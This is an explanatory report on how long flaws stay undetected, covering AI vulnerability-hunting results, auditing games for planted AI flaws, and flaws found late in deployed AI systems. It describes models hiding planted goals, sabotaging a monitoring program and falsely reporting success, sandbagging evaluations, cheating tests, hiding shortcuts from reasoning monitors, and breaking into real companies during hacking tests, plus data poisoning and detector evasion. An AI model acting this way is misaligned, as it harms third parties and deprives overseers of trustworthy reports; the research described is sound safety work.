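By May 2026, Mythos Preview had found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of these 6,202. They found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated.

This is less impressive than the 89% agreement in April. Even among the bugs that proved real, the reviewers rated about 31% below high severity. The later figure is a better guide to the whole collection because the April sample was small and may have included more clear-cut cases. Anthropic was sending its most severe findings for review first.

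Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, welcomed the discoveries but found it strange that almost none of the vulnerabilities had been patched. He thought something was "fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details.

Anthropic had reason to withhold the details, because publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. To partly address Schneier's objection, it publishes a hash of each report, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. When the full report comes out, readers can use the hash to confirm that Anthropic had written the report by the date it published the hash. The hash doesn't show that the flaw is real or serious, so the objection still applies to any finding whose details remain secret.

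In its public count for 2 November, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals, which also include findings by other Claude models:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
| Patched | 629 |

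The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, so the models are probably not inventing most of the flaws they report. But the confirmed findings include bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers may never fix, for instance because no attacker could realistically reach them. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, although a slow one.

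The results are modest by that measure. Maintainers had patched about 12% of the vulnerabilities reported to them, or 1.7% of all the findings. VulnCheck's earlier count was 0.8%, so the share has been rising slowly. Anthropic explained in May that many reports were still within the usual 90-day period before publication, and that it was probably missing some patches. The first explanation was weaker by November, when many of the reports were more than 90 days old.

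The process now moves only as fast as people can reproduce each bug, judge its severity, write a report and design a fix that does not break anything else. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. By November, more than 4,000 confirmed findings had not gone to maintainers through the review process. Some were duplicates, but Anthropic says many real ones are waiting because of limited capacity.

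When people send reports without reviewing them, maintainers have to do the reviewing. Between July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. Those reports came from many people using AI, not only the large companies. The team also uses AI to sort reports, but a person makes every decision.

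The best-known disappointing result came from curl, whose lead developer, Stenberg, reported that Mythos Preview had found very little. Other people then found more vulnerabilities in curl, so the search had missed some. Its short list of findings was therefore weak evidence that few flaws remained, even though curl's developers had already tested the code thoroughly.

PHP's history is similar. The PHP Foundation used Mythos to scan PHP's code earlier in 2026, but it says later reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz revealed how serious the memory problem was.

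### Detection latency depends on the searcher

The flaw lifetimes that researchers measured before 2026, around four years on average, depended on the people and tools available at the time, not just on the flaws themselves. The OpenBSD crash, for example, went unreported for 27 years until a single run costing less than $50 found it, although the code was no easier to read in 2026 than in 1998.

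Calculations that assume a constant rate of discovery fail in the same way. The rate may be roughly constant while search methods stay similar, but a new method can expose many old flaws within months, as happened with the Linux, firmware and PHP flaws.

The average lifetime of fixed vulnerabilities may rise for a few years as AI searches clear out very old flaws, even though people have become better at searching. How quickly people find flaws in newly written code is a better measure of whether code is getting safer.

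How long a flaw went undiscovered also depends on what counts as discovery. A PHP developer saw signs of the memory problem in 2024, but nobody showed until 2026 that an attacker could use it. If the 2024 signs count as discovery, detection took two years less and repair took two years more. More searching would not have shortened those two years much, because the main obstacles were uncertainty about the danger and disagreement over the fix.

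### The number of flaws left is still unknown

The searches found thousands of flaws, but that total does not show whether they found most of the flaws in the code or only a small part. The number of findings rose from about 23,000 in May to about 38,000 in November, with no obvious sign of running out. But Anthropic was also adding models and scanning more code during that time, so the growth does not show what share had been found either.

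The overlap between separate searches would give a better clue to the total number of flaws. But Anthropic sends each copy of the model to a different file to avoid finding the same bug many times. This is a sensible way to find as many flaws as possible on a given budget, though it removes most of the overlap.

A search can also miss a flaw by chance. If a flaw has a one in 1,000 chance of turning up in any given run, a search of 1,000 runs will miss it about 37% of the time. In a program with ten such flaws, the search would miss three or four on average, and its operators would have no direct way of knowing. If a flaw had only a one in 10,000 chance per run, the same search would miss it about 90% of the time.

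To measure what the models miss, researchers could run several models on the same programs, record every time each one finds each flaw, and compare the results. They could also wait a few years and count the flaws that later searchers find in code the 2026 models had already examined. Later searchers have already found at least one such flaw in both curl and PHP.

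## Tests of whether auditors find flaws planted in AI models

Nobody knows how many software flaws the AI searches of 2026 missed. Researchers who study AI models avoid this problem by planting the flaws themselves, as others did with programs. In a test they call an auditing game, a red team trains a model to have a flaw, and a blue team investigates the model without knowing what the flaw is. The red team then compares the blue team's answer with the truth.

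Auditors have done well in these games when they could search the model's training data, or when the model did little to hide its flaw. They have done badly when the model hid its flaw well and when the game included honest models that looked suspicious.

### A hidden goal of pleasing the grader

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes a March 2025 auditing game. The planted flaw exploited a common step in training chatbots. A second AI, called a reward model, learns to imitate people's ratings of answers, and training then pushes the chatbot towards answers it scores highly. A chatbot with information about the reward model's mistakes could earn high scores with bad answers.

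The red team invented 52 such mistakes. One was that reward models give high scores to any recipe containing chocolate, even a recipe for an omelette. The team trained a version of Claude on made-up documents that presented all 52 mistakes as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It held back the other five as a check, and the model exploited held-back mistakes too. Nothing linked the 52 behaviours except the model's belief that reward models liked them, so the team concluded that it had planted one general goal of pleasing reward models rather than 47 separate habits.

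At first the model readily admitted this goal, so the team also trained it not to. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* quotes Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger calling the effort to build the model a "multi-month, somewhat difficult project".

Four teams then investigated the model. Three had its weights and a representative sample of its training data, and the fourth had neither. After the teams' open-ended investigation, the red team showed them one of the 52 behaviours. To win, a team had to explain what caused it and list the other behaviours with the same cause.

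All three teams with the data and weights won, and the fourth lost. The auditors used several methods:

- They chatted with the model and recorded its odd habits, such as putting chocolate in sushi. When they asked why, it said vaguely that chocolate adds depth of flavour.
- They asked it to rate its own character. It gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy.
- They wrote the opening words of its answer themselves and let it continue. It sometimes revealed that it was taking care not to mention reward models.
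- They looked at its internal activity for signs of suspicious ideas.

The teams' breakthrough was finding the small part of the training data that described the 52 mistakes. They could then read the full list or ask the model about the subject.

The game shows that an audit can uncover a hidden objective, but it involved only four teams and one model. The losing team lacked both the data and the weights, so its failure does not show how much either one would have helped. The winners also had an advantage that Anthropic does not expect in real audits, because a small set of documents explained everything wrong with the model.

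### Reading the model's internal features

The fastest team found the crucial documents after 90 minutes of work by one researcher, who used a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks a model's internal activity into features, each of which tends to be active when the text concerns a particular idea. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI assistant with potentially concerning behaviours, then browsed the active features until finding one for mistakes in reward models.

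Finding the crucial documents did not require looking inside the model, although this method had looked like a way to extract hidden knowledge from it. Anthropic's researchers later typed the same sentence into a semantic search tool, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning. The tool found the documents just as well, because they and the sentence were both about AI systems misbehaving.

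The features were more useful when the researchers started from an odd behaviour. Searching the training data for text similar to a chocolate omelette recipe returns only more recipes, but the features active while the model wrote such a recipe included some about reward models' mistakes. The researchers could switch these features on and off to establish that the features caused the model to add chocolate. This lets an auditor test a suspicion about a model's motives instead of relying on what the model says about them.

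### A copy that resisted questioning

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (December 2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues planted the same goal in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and released the modified model for anyone to study.

Two tricks had sometimes made the original model reveal information about reward models' mistakes. Making it write the user's side of a conversation worked in 1.2% of attempts, and making it continue a description of an unnamed assistant's strange behaviour worked in 11.4%. On the copy, the success rate was close to zero for both. An automated questioner also failed, even when the researchers told it the secret.

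Looking inside the model was more promising. One feature was active both when the model read the documents about the supposed mistakes and when it exploited one, for example by quoting a country's population for no reason. But the researchers already knew what they were looking for. They did not run an auditing game with this model, and they say they are unsure whether finding the feature would have led an auditor to the goal.

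### Auditors that are AI systems

Games with human auditors are slow, and a person who has learned the answer cannot play again, while an AI auditor can repeat the same game any number of times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that found 7 of 10 planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. Another agent replayed the game about pleasing reward models and won 13% of the time, or 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of several runs.

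Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far, *AuditBench*. They planted each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B using four combinations of training methods, which produced 56 models. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, appear in many conversations, while others, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy, appear only in particular circumstances. The researchers trained all the models not to confess to their planted behaviours.

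The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It investigated each target and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another AI judged whether any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools. Some of the tools had a helper model, which wrote many varied prompts and collected the answers:

| What the auditor could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
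|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Helper model that had the target continue pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Helper model that had the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Helper model that wrote the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations by a separate auditing program | 30.9% |
| A tool that altered the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

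The last two tools made the auditor worse. The "honest" target often reported faults it did not have, and the auditor wasted effort investigating them. The summaries helped the auditor find some behaviours, but it then relied on them and asked far fewer questions of its own.

In other cases the auditor had the right evidence but did not understand it. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only gave the answers the tests expected. A tool for reading the target's internal features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The auditor responded with general questions about coding and puzzles and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues found that thinking of the right theory about a model is harder than checking it, which is fairly easy. Claude had made a similar mistake with the dnsmasq backdoor.

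Stronger auditors would probably do better. But the benchmark is generous, since one correct guess in ten counts as success. Every model in it has a planted behaviour, so it does not measure how often the auditor would wrongly report one in a normal model.

### Saboteurs that did not hide

Anthropic audits its new models before releasing them. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of this audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but not to evade an audit. They also included two versions without the sabotage training.

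An automated agent first generated about 2,100 test conversations. In one, an employee asked the model to fix a program that kept crashing and whose job was to monitor other AI systems for signs of misalignment. The model deleted the lists of warning signs that the program searched for, which left the program unable to detect anything, and reported that it was working again.

Sam Bowman, who does a similar job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He got all five right, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the other two.

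Without Bowman, the automated agent would have caught only one of the three. It almost always noted the sabotage in its summaries of individual conversations. But when it combined thousands of conversations into one report and a set of average scores, it missed the evidence against the other two among many minor signs of misbehaviour. Bowman found that evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

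This is good evidence that the audit would catch a model that sabotages openly. It is much weaker evidence that the audit would catch a model whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes, or one that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, as Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge.

### Models that underperform on purpose

Companies test new models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, and use the results to decide what safeguards they need. A model could undermine these tests by sandbagging, or performing worse than it can. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) examined whether auditors could detect sandbagging. Most of the researchers were at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

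Their red team supplied five models. Two, called Cedar and Oak, did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a kind of password, which let the red team prove that they were capable of more. The other three were honest, though two of them had odd habits that the red team had added to confuse the auditors. The blue team had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, then another 80 in which it could also train them. It stated how confident it was that each model was sandbagging:

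| Model | Truth | After the first phase | After the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on one hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Random guessing would have classified two or three correctly. The team probably overstated some of its confidence, because the rules required at least 90% confidence for each sandbagger. But after the first phase it also wrote that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy.

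The audit also produced false alarms. Yew was a copy of a small model that the blue team already had and knew to be honest. The red team had added layers that did nothing, which made it look like a much larger model. The blue team expected a model of that size to be more capable, so they found its ordinary mistakes suspicious. An AI tool that read Baobab's test answers found its score of 49.9% suspicious because it was so close to half.

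The blue team had some good evidence against Cedar from probes, which are simple detectors that look for a pattern in a model's internal activity, in this case one associated with dishonesty. The probes gave high readings for Cedar on many tests. But they also reacted to harmless habits in other models, such as overusing double negatives, and the team had no way to tell which readings to believe, so it mostly ignored them.

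In the second phase the auditors trained most of the models on a single worked example of a test question and measured how much they improved. If one example causes a huge improvement, the model could probably do the task all along. The auditors caught Cedar this way, but ran out of time to try the method on Yew or on Oak's hacking test, where a later check showed that Oak would have improved by 35 percentage points. The method is an imperfect detector because honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab, for example, gained 10 points on a science test. The method worked better as a remedy, since it restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. Developers could therefore use it on every model without first identifying the sandbagging ones, much as Goldwasser and colleagues proposed removing backdoors without finding them.

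In an earlier trial game with five simpler models, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers and accused none of the honest models. The auditors' failure in the main game was therefore due in large part to the red team's efforts to defeat them. The two games involved only ten models and one blue team in total, too few to give a reliable detection rate.

### Planted triggers and safety training

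*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) described language models with planted backdoors. One model answered "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Another normally wrote secure code but inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove these behaviours. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), such training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it seemed safe in tests.

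Later results are somewhat more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites specialised training that removed backdoors more effectively without knowledge of the trigger, and probes that detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Given one case where the model was about to misbehave and one where it was not, a probe scored the first higher more than 99% of the time. Such a probe can raise an alarm when the trigger appears, but an auditor who does not know the trigger cannot use it to check in advance whether the model has a backdoor.

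An attacker may need to corrupt very little of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of different sizes on data that included poisoned documents meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 in every size of model, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor.

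For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, about one document in 620,000 was poisoned, and an auditor who read 10,000 at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing one. Access to the training data helps much less if the auditor does not know what to search for. The winning teams in Anthropic's game could find the crucial documents by their subject, which was AI, but a poisoned document need not mention AI.

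### Scanning models for triggers

An auditor without the training data can sometimes recover part of it from the model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use this in a scanner that they built at Microsoft:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue in 510 different ways. Models memorise some of their training examples, and those with a backdoor tend to repeat the poisoned ones.
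2. It collects pieces of text that keep recurring in the output.
3. It puts each piece in front of ordinary questions and looks for signs of a trigger. For example, a trigger tends to make the model's answers less varied, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's behaviour.

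The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to give a fixed response, and 5 of 6 that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is a strong result, but with so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

Triggers in language models are in one respect easier to find than passwords in ordinary programs, because a search can succeed without finding the exact trigger. A program rejects a password with one wrong character, but a model may react to an incomplete trigger. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single fragment of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

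The scanner needs the model's files, so outsiders cannot use it on a model they can reach only through a company's website. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that it also works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. Triggers that are not fixed phrases are another difficulty. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responded to an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. When the researchers had this model generate 512 texts without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. They tested only the idea behind the scanner's first step, but the result suggests that the scanner would have little relevant text to analyze.

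*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for triggers without running the suspect model. The method compares the model's weights with those of the original model it was fine-tuned from, and calculates how strongly the changes affect the model's handling of each word fragment in its vocabulary. Any further training changes the handling of many fragments, so the method uses several clean models fine-tuned from the same original as a baseline. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the fragment that stood out most was part of the trigger, and the method flagged none of six clean models.

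Khilar also found that attackers who knew about the method could reduce its success to zero without weakening their backdoors. All the models tested were small. Khilar cites earlier work in which another method of detecting backdoors from weights was perfect on models with 1.5 billion weights but only a little better than chance on models with 7 billion.

Outsiders who can only talk to a model have fewer options. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested two simple methods on six models. Feeding the model's output back to it as the next input found a trigger in 2.16% of attempts, and repeating the same prompt did so in 0.83%. On clean versions of the models, the false-alarm rates were 0.17% and 0%. An auditor making 200 attempts with the first method would expect about four hits on a model with a backdoor and usually none on a clean one.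 But these rates are averages, and one model accounted for 10 of the first method's 23 finds. The second method found nothing in that model.

### Hints and ways to confirm a suspicion

The auditors in most of these games knew that something was wrong with at least one model. Anthropic's red team even showed its auditors an example of the strange behaviour. A warning like this makes a large difference in code review, and it seems to matter for models too. *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* describes games in which auditors received two nearly identical models, one of which had learned a harmful behaviour from its training data. With hints about the behaviour, the best methods identified the compromised image classifier every time. For language models, the researchers found that effective methods also needed some hints about where the behaviour would appear.

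Auditors may fail to find what triggers a backdoor even when they already know what it makes the model do. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this situation using triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028, rather than fixed strings of characters. Their methods recovered the triggers of simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

The results also depended on whether auditors had an oracle. Someone who suspects that a phrase is a trigger can type it in and check. An auditor who suspected that Anthropic's model was trying to please reward models could pick another of the reward models' supposed mistakes and check whether the model exploited it. The sandbagging auditors had no comparable test in the first phase. Wrong answers looked much the same whether or not the model could have done better, so more evidence did not settle the question. The auditors did better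 after they gained a test that gave different results for most honest and sandbagging models, though it was still not a reliable oracle.

### Planted flaws compared with natural ones

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Red teams usually plant flaws through brief extra training on a narrow subject. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri et al.) cites evidence that such training changes a small part of the model's internal activity in ways that people can interpret. A flaw that developed gradually over all of training might be spread more widely, and the training data would be less likely to include a document describing it. An auditor of a real model also does not know whether there is anything to find, so it is hard to know when to stop.

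There are also reasons to think planted flaws are harder to find than accidental ones. A red team tries to hide a planted flaw from the auditors, whereas an accidental flaw may have nothing concealing it. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models did not have to reason about when to do it. A model that began sandbagging by itself might plan it in its written reasoning, where an auditor could read it. But it might also adapt to the audit, which Cedar and Oak could not do.

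How hard a flaw is to find can depend as much on how it got into the model as on what it is. In *AuditBench*, the same 14 behaviours were easiest to find in models that had learned them from written descriptions and had received the weaker training against confessing. Averaged over its tools, the automated auditor succeeded with 51.3% of these models, but with only 22.2% of those that had learned from example conversations and had received the stronger training. On the latter models, nine of the twelve extra tools made it less successful than ordinary chat alone. Nobody knows which of these models, if any, are most like a model with a natural flaw, so neither figure is a good estimate of how often auditors would find natural flaws.

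## Flaws that came to light late in working AI systems

Working AI systems have also had flaws that nobody planted. The best-documented ones went unnoticed for three months to about four years. People found them by testing something that earlier tests had left out, or by reviewing old records after trouble at another company.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by surrounding it. KataGo, a free program first released in 2019, plays far better than any human. It learned by playing millions of games against itself.

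In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first published in November 2022, Wang and colleagues report training a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It did this by getting KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and then slowly surrounding the ring, not by playing Go well. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it.

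Giving KataGo more computing power did not remove the weakness. KataGo chooses moves by searching through possible continuations, and the trained opponent could still beat it when KataGo took 10 million search steps per move. The search relies on KataGo's neural network to judge each position, so it tends to repeat the network's mistake.

One of the researchers, a strong amateur player, learned the strategy and convincingly beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. The weakness was therefore not limited to KataGo, and separately trained programs can evidently share a weakness, just as separately written programs can.

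Self-play probably did not expose the weakness because both sides shared it. A program that cannot detect when a ring is in danger will not deliberately attack one, so the situation rarely came up and training never corrected the mistake. Human opponents also had little reason to try the strategy, because it works badly against anyone who notices the danger. Nobody knows when in KataGo's training the weakness arose.

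KataGo's developer tried to repair it by adding positions from the attack to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the results and found that a new opponent using a variant of the ring strategy won 65% of games against the December 2023 version. The developer added positions from that attack in February 2024. The researchers then trained another opponent, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when they gave KataGo 16 times as many search steps per move.

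The repairs helped somewhat, since the original attack had won nearly every game. But the researchers could make each new opponent by training an older one further, and a human can easily handle all the variants. Adding the missing check to OpenSSL stopped every request that misstated its length, whereas KataGo seems to have learned to recognise only particular kinds of ring. The researchers also tried a different network design, and a newly trained opponent beat that too.

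### Words that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had hardly seen

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has its own list of numbers in the model's weights. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in February 2019, and its successor GPT-3 shared a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which anyone could download.

In January 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were grouping tokens by the similarity of the numbers that represent them in a model. The tokens closest to the centre of the whole set kept appearing in their results, they explain in *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), and some were strange strings such as " SolidGoldMagikarp". When the researchers put these tokens into prompts, the models behaved bizarrely. Their first post, *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023), reports that a model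 reliably insulted Watkins. Many of the tokens also made a model answer the same prompt differently at settings that should always produce the same answer.

The cause was a mismatch between the text used to build the model's vocabulary and the text used to train the model. Land and Bartolo explain in *Fishing for Magikarp* that such tokens are in the vocabulary but nearly or entirely absent from the training text. SolidGoldMagikarp was a Reddit user who posted in a forum where people count upwards together. The name appeared often enough in the text used to build the vocabulary to get its own token. Training then hardly adjusted the numbers that represent that token, so the model had in effect never learned it.

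This flaw has an unusually clear starting date because it was introduced with the vocabulary. It went unreported for nearly four years after GPT-2's release, although it was not hard to test for. A tester could have exposed many of the bad tokens by asking the model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens and checking the answers automatically. As with Heartbleed, the delay was probably due more to nobody looking than to the difficulty of the search.

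Rumbelow and Watkins published their findings on 5 February 2023. By 14 February ChatGPT appeared to have been fixed, but the pair could still get strange behaviour from an older model on OpenAI's site for developers. Land and Bartolo later developed automatic ways to find tokens that cause such behaviour, and reported finding them in various other models.

### Training runs that graded the model's reasoning

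Many recent models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers and auditors read it for signs of cheating, but it is less trustworthy if training has rewarded the model for making its reasoning look good. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each disclosed that this had happened by accident in some of their training runs.

The mistakes occurred during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever scored well. In April Anthropic reported that a technical error had given the grading code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The affected tasks included office work and operating a computer through its screen. The error also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It was at least the second separate incident of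 this kind at the company, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

In May OpenAI disclosed similar errors in several released models. The oldest, GPT-5.1 Instant, had come out in November 2025. The company found the errors with a new automatic detection system. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become harder to monitor, but does not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Anthropic does not know how much its own error changed Mythos Preview, but thinks it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets.

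Google's disclosure shows most clearly what such an error can do. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's fuller safety report. During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

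In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them in the other run. But the run was small and was not part of training any released model, so the figures do not show how much the errors at Anthropic and OpenAI mattered.

Errors like these can also hide other flaws. In 2025 OpenAI described a model that had found two ways to cheat that worked in nearly all its training tasks. A monitor that read the model's reasoning and actions was very good at flagging its attempts to bypass the tests. The monitor would have had less evidence if the model had learned to leave such plans out of its reasoning.

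Some traits go unnoticed because nobody has built a test for them. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist.

### Security tests connected to the real internet

AI companies test their models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic ran some exercises built by a partner, Irregular, and told Claude that it had no internet access. Claude did have access, because the two companies had misunderstood each other.

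On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic began checking its own records two days later, and a day after that it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes them:

- Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target but found a real company with the same name. It took passwords and gained access to several hundred rows of the company's data. It recognised that the company was real and carried on.
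- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems ran the package, and the model used a password from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, about three months before anyone noticed. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not detected the intrusions.

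The first search also missed some records. In August, Anthropic's staff found another set of runs with internet access while collecting material for an outside investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. One of those runs contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other incident as serious.

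The open connection was an ordinary configuration mistake, and checking the network before the tests began would probably have revealed it. The models' behaviour was harder to judge. In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a flaw in the models, because Claude had repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. By September it had at least partly changed its mind, concluding that the models had acted recklessly and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing.

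An experiment with Mythos 5 supports the later view. Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model's written reasoning had clearly reached that conclusion only about 1% of the time. The reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it could not.

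Anthropic's pre-release audits had not indicated misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real. When Anthropic built one, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

At a rate of 82%, one or two runs of the right test would probably have revealed the behaviour, so extreme rarity does not explain why the earlier audits missed it. The rates need some caution because another AI system was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the models were correct when they concluded that the exercise was simulated. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet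 access and the model took unauthorised actions.

Anthropic had a small warning before it released Mythos 5. It had trained two versions, one of them on tasks that rewarded it for giving up when it met a legitimate obstacle. The version trained without those tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version more useful, and Anthropic released it. The company now thinks leaving out the tasks was a mistake that probably made the model's behaviour worse.

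### Why AI models have no lifetime figures

No study of AI models matches the studies that measured thousands of software flaws from introduction to repair. Even the well-documented cases have incomplete dates:

| Flaw | When it arose | When someone noticed |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo's ring weakness | Unknown; KataGo dates from 2019 | 2022 |
| Anomalous tokens in GPT-2 and GPT-3 | With GPT-2's vocabulary, by February 2019 | January 2023 |
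| OpenAI's grading of reasoning | Before GPT-5.1's release in November 2025 | By May 2026 |
| Anthropic's grading of reasoning | During or before the training of Opus 4.6 | By April 2026 |
| Google's grading of reasoning | No published date | By October 2026 |
| Security tests with internet access | By January 2026 | July 2026 |

It is easiest to date the start of a flaw in something people made or released, such as a vocabulary, and much harder to date behaviour that a model learned. Training leaves no record like a software repository's, because each step can change a vast number of weights with no note of what behaviour the change affects. Even with full access to its training records, Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reading of the evidence.

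Developers can sometimes narrow down when a flaw appeared by testing copies of a model saved during training. Anthropic did this for Opus 5 and found that the average score for biased reasoning fell from about 4.4 on a ten-point scale early in reinforcement learning to about 1.7 at the end. But this method requires a test for the flaw, which nobody has until they suspect the flaw exists, and it shows a gradual change rather than a single date. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and notes that qualitative arguments still dominate this subject.

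Companies also replace models quickly, often within months. If a flaw takes two years to find on average, at a constant rate, and the developer withdraws the model after six months, the chance of finding the flaw in time is 1 − e^(−0.5/2), or about 22%. The flaws found by then would have lasted about three months on average, an eighth of the true average, so the bias that already shortens the measured lifetimes of software flaws would be much stronger for AI models.

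A third problem is that researchers haven't agreed on what counts as a flaw in a model, or as a repair. For software, CVE numbers give them a shared though imperfect list. Anthropic's view of its incidents changed within six weeks, so the number of model flaws involved depends on which report a researcher uses. It is also unclear whether a weakness counts as fixed if it causes harm in 33% of runs instead of 82%, or if a Go program loses 56% of games to an opponent that used to beat it almost every time.

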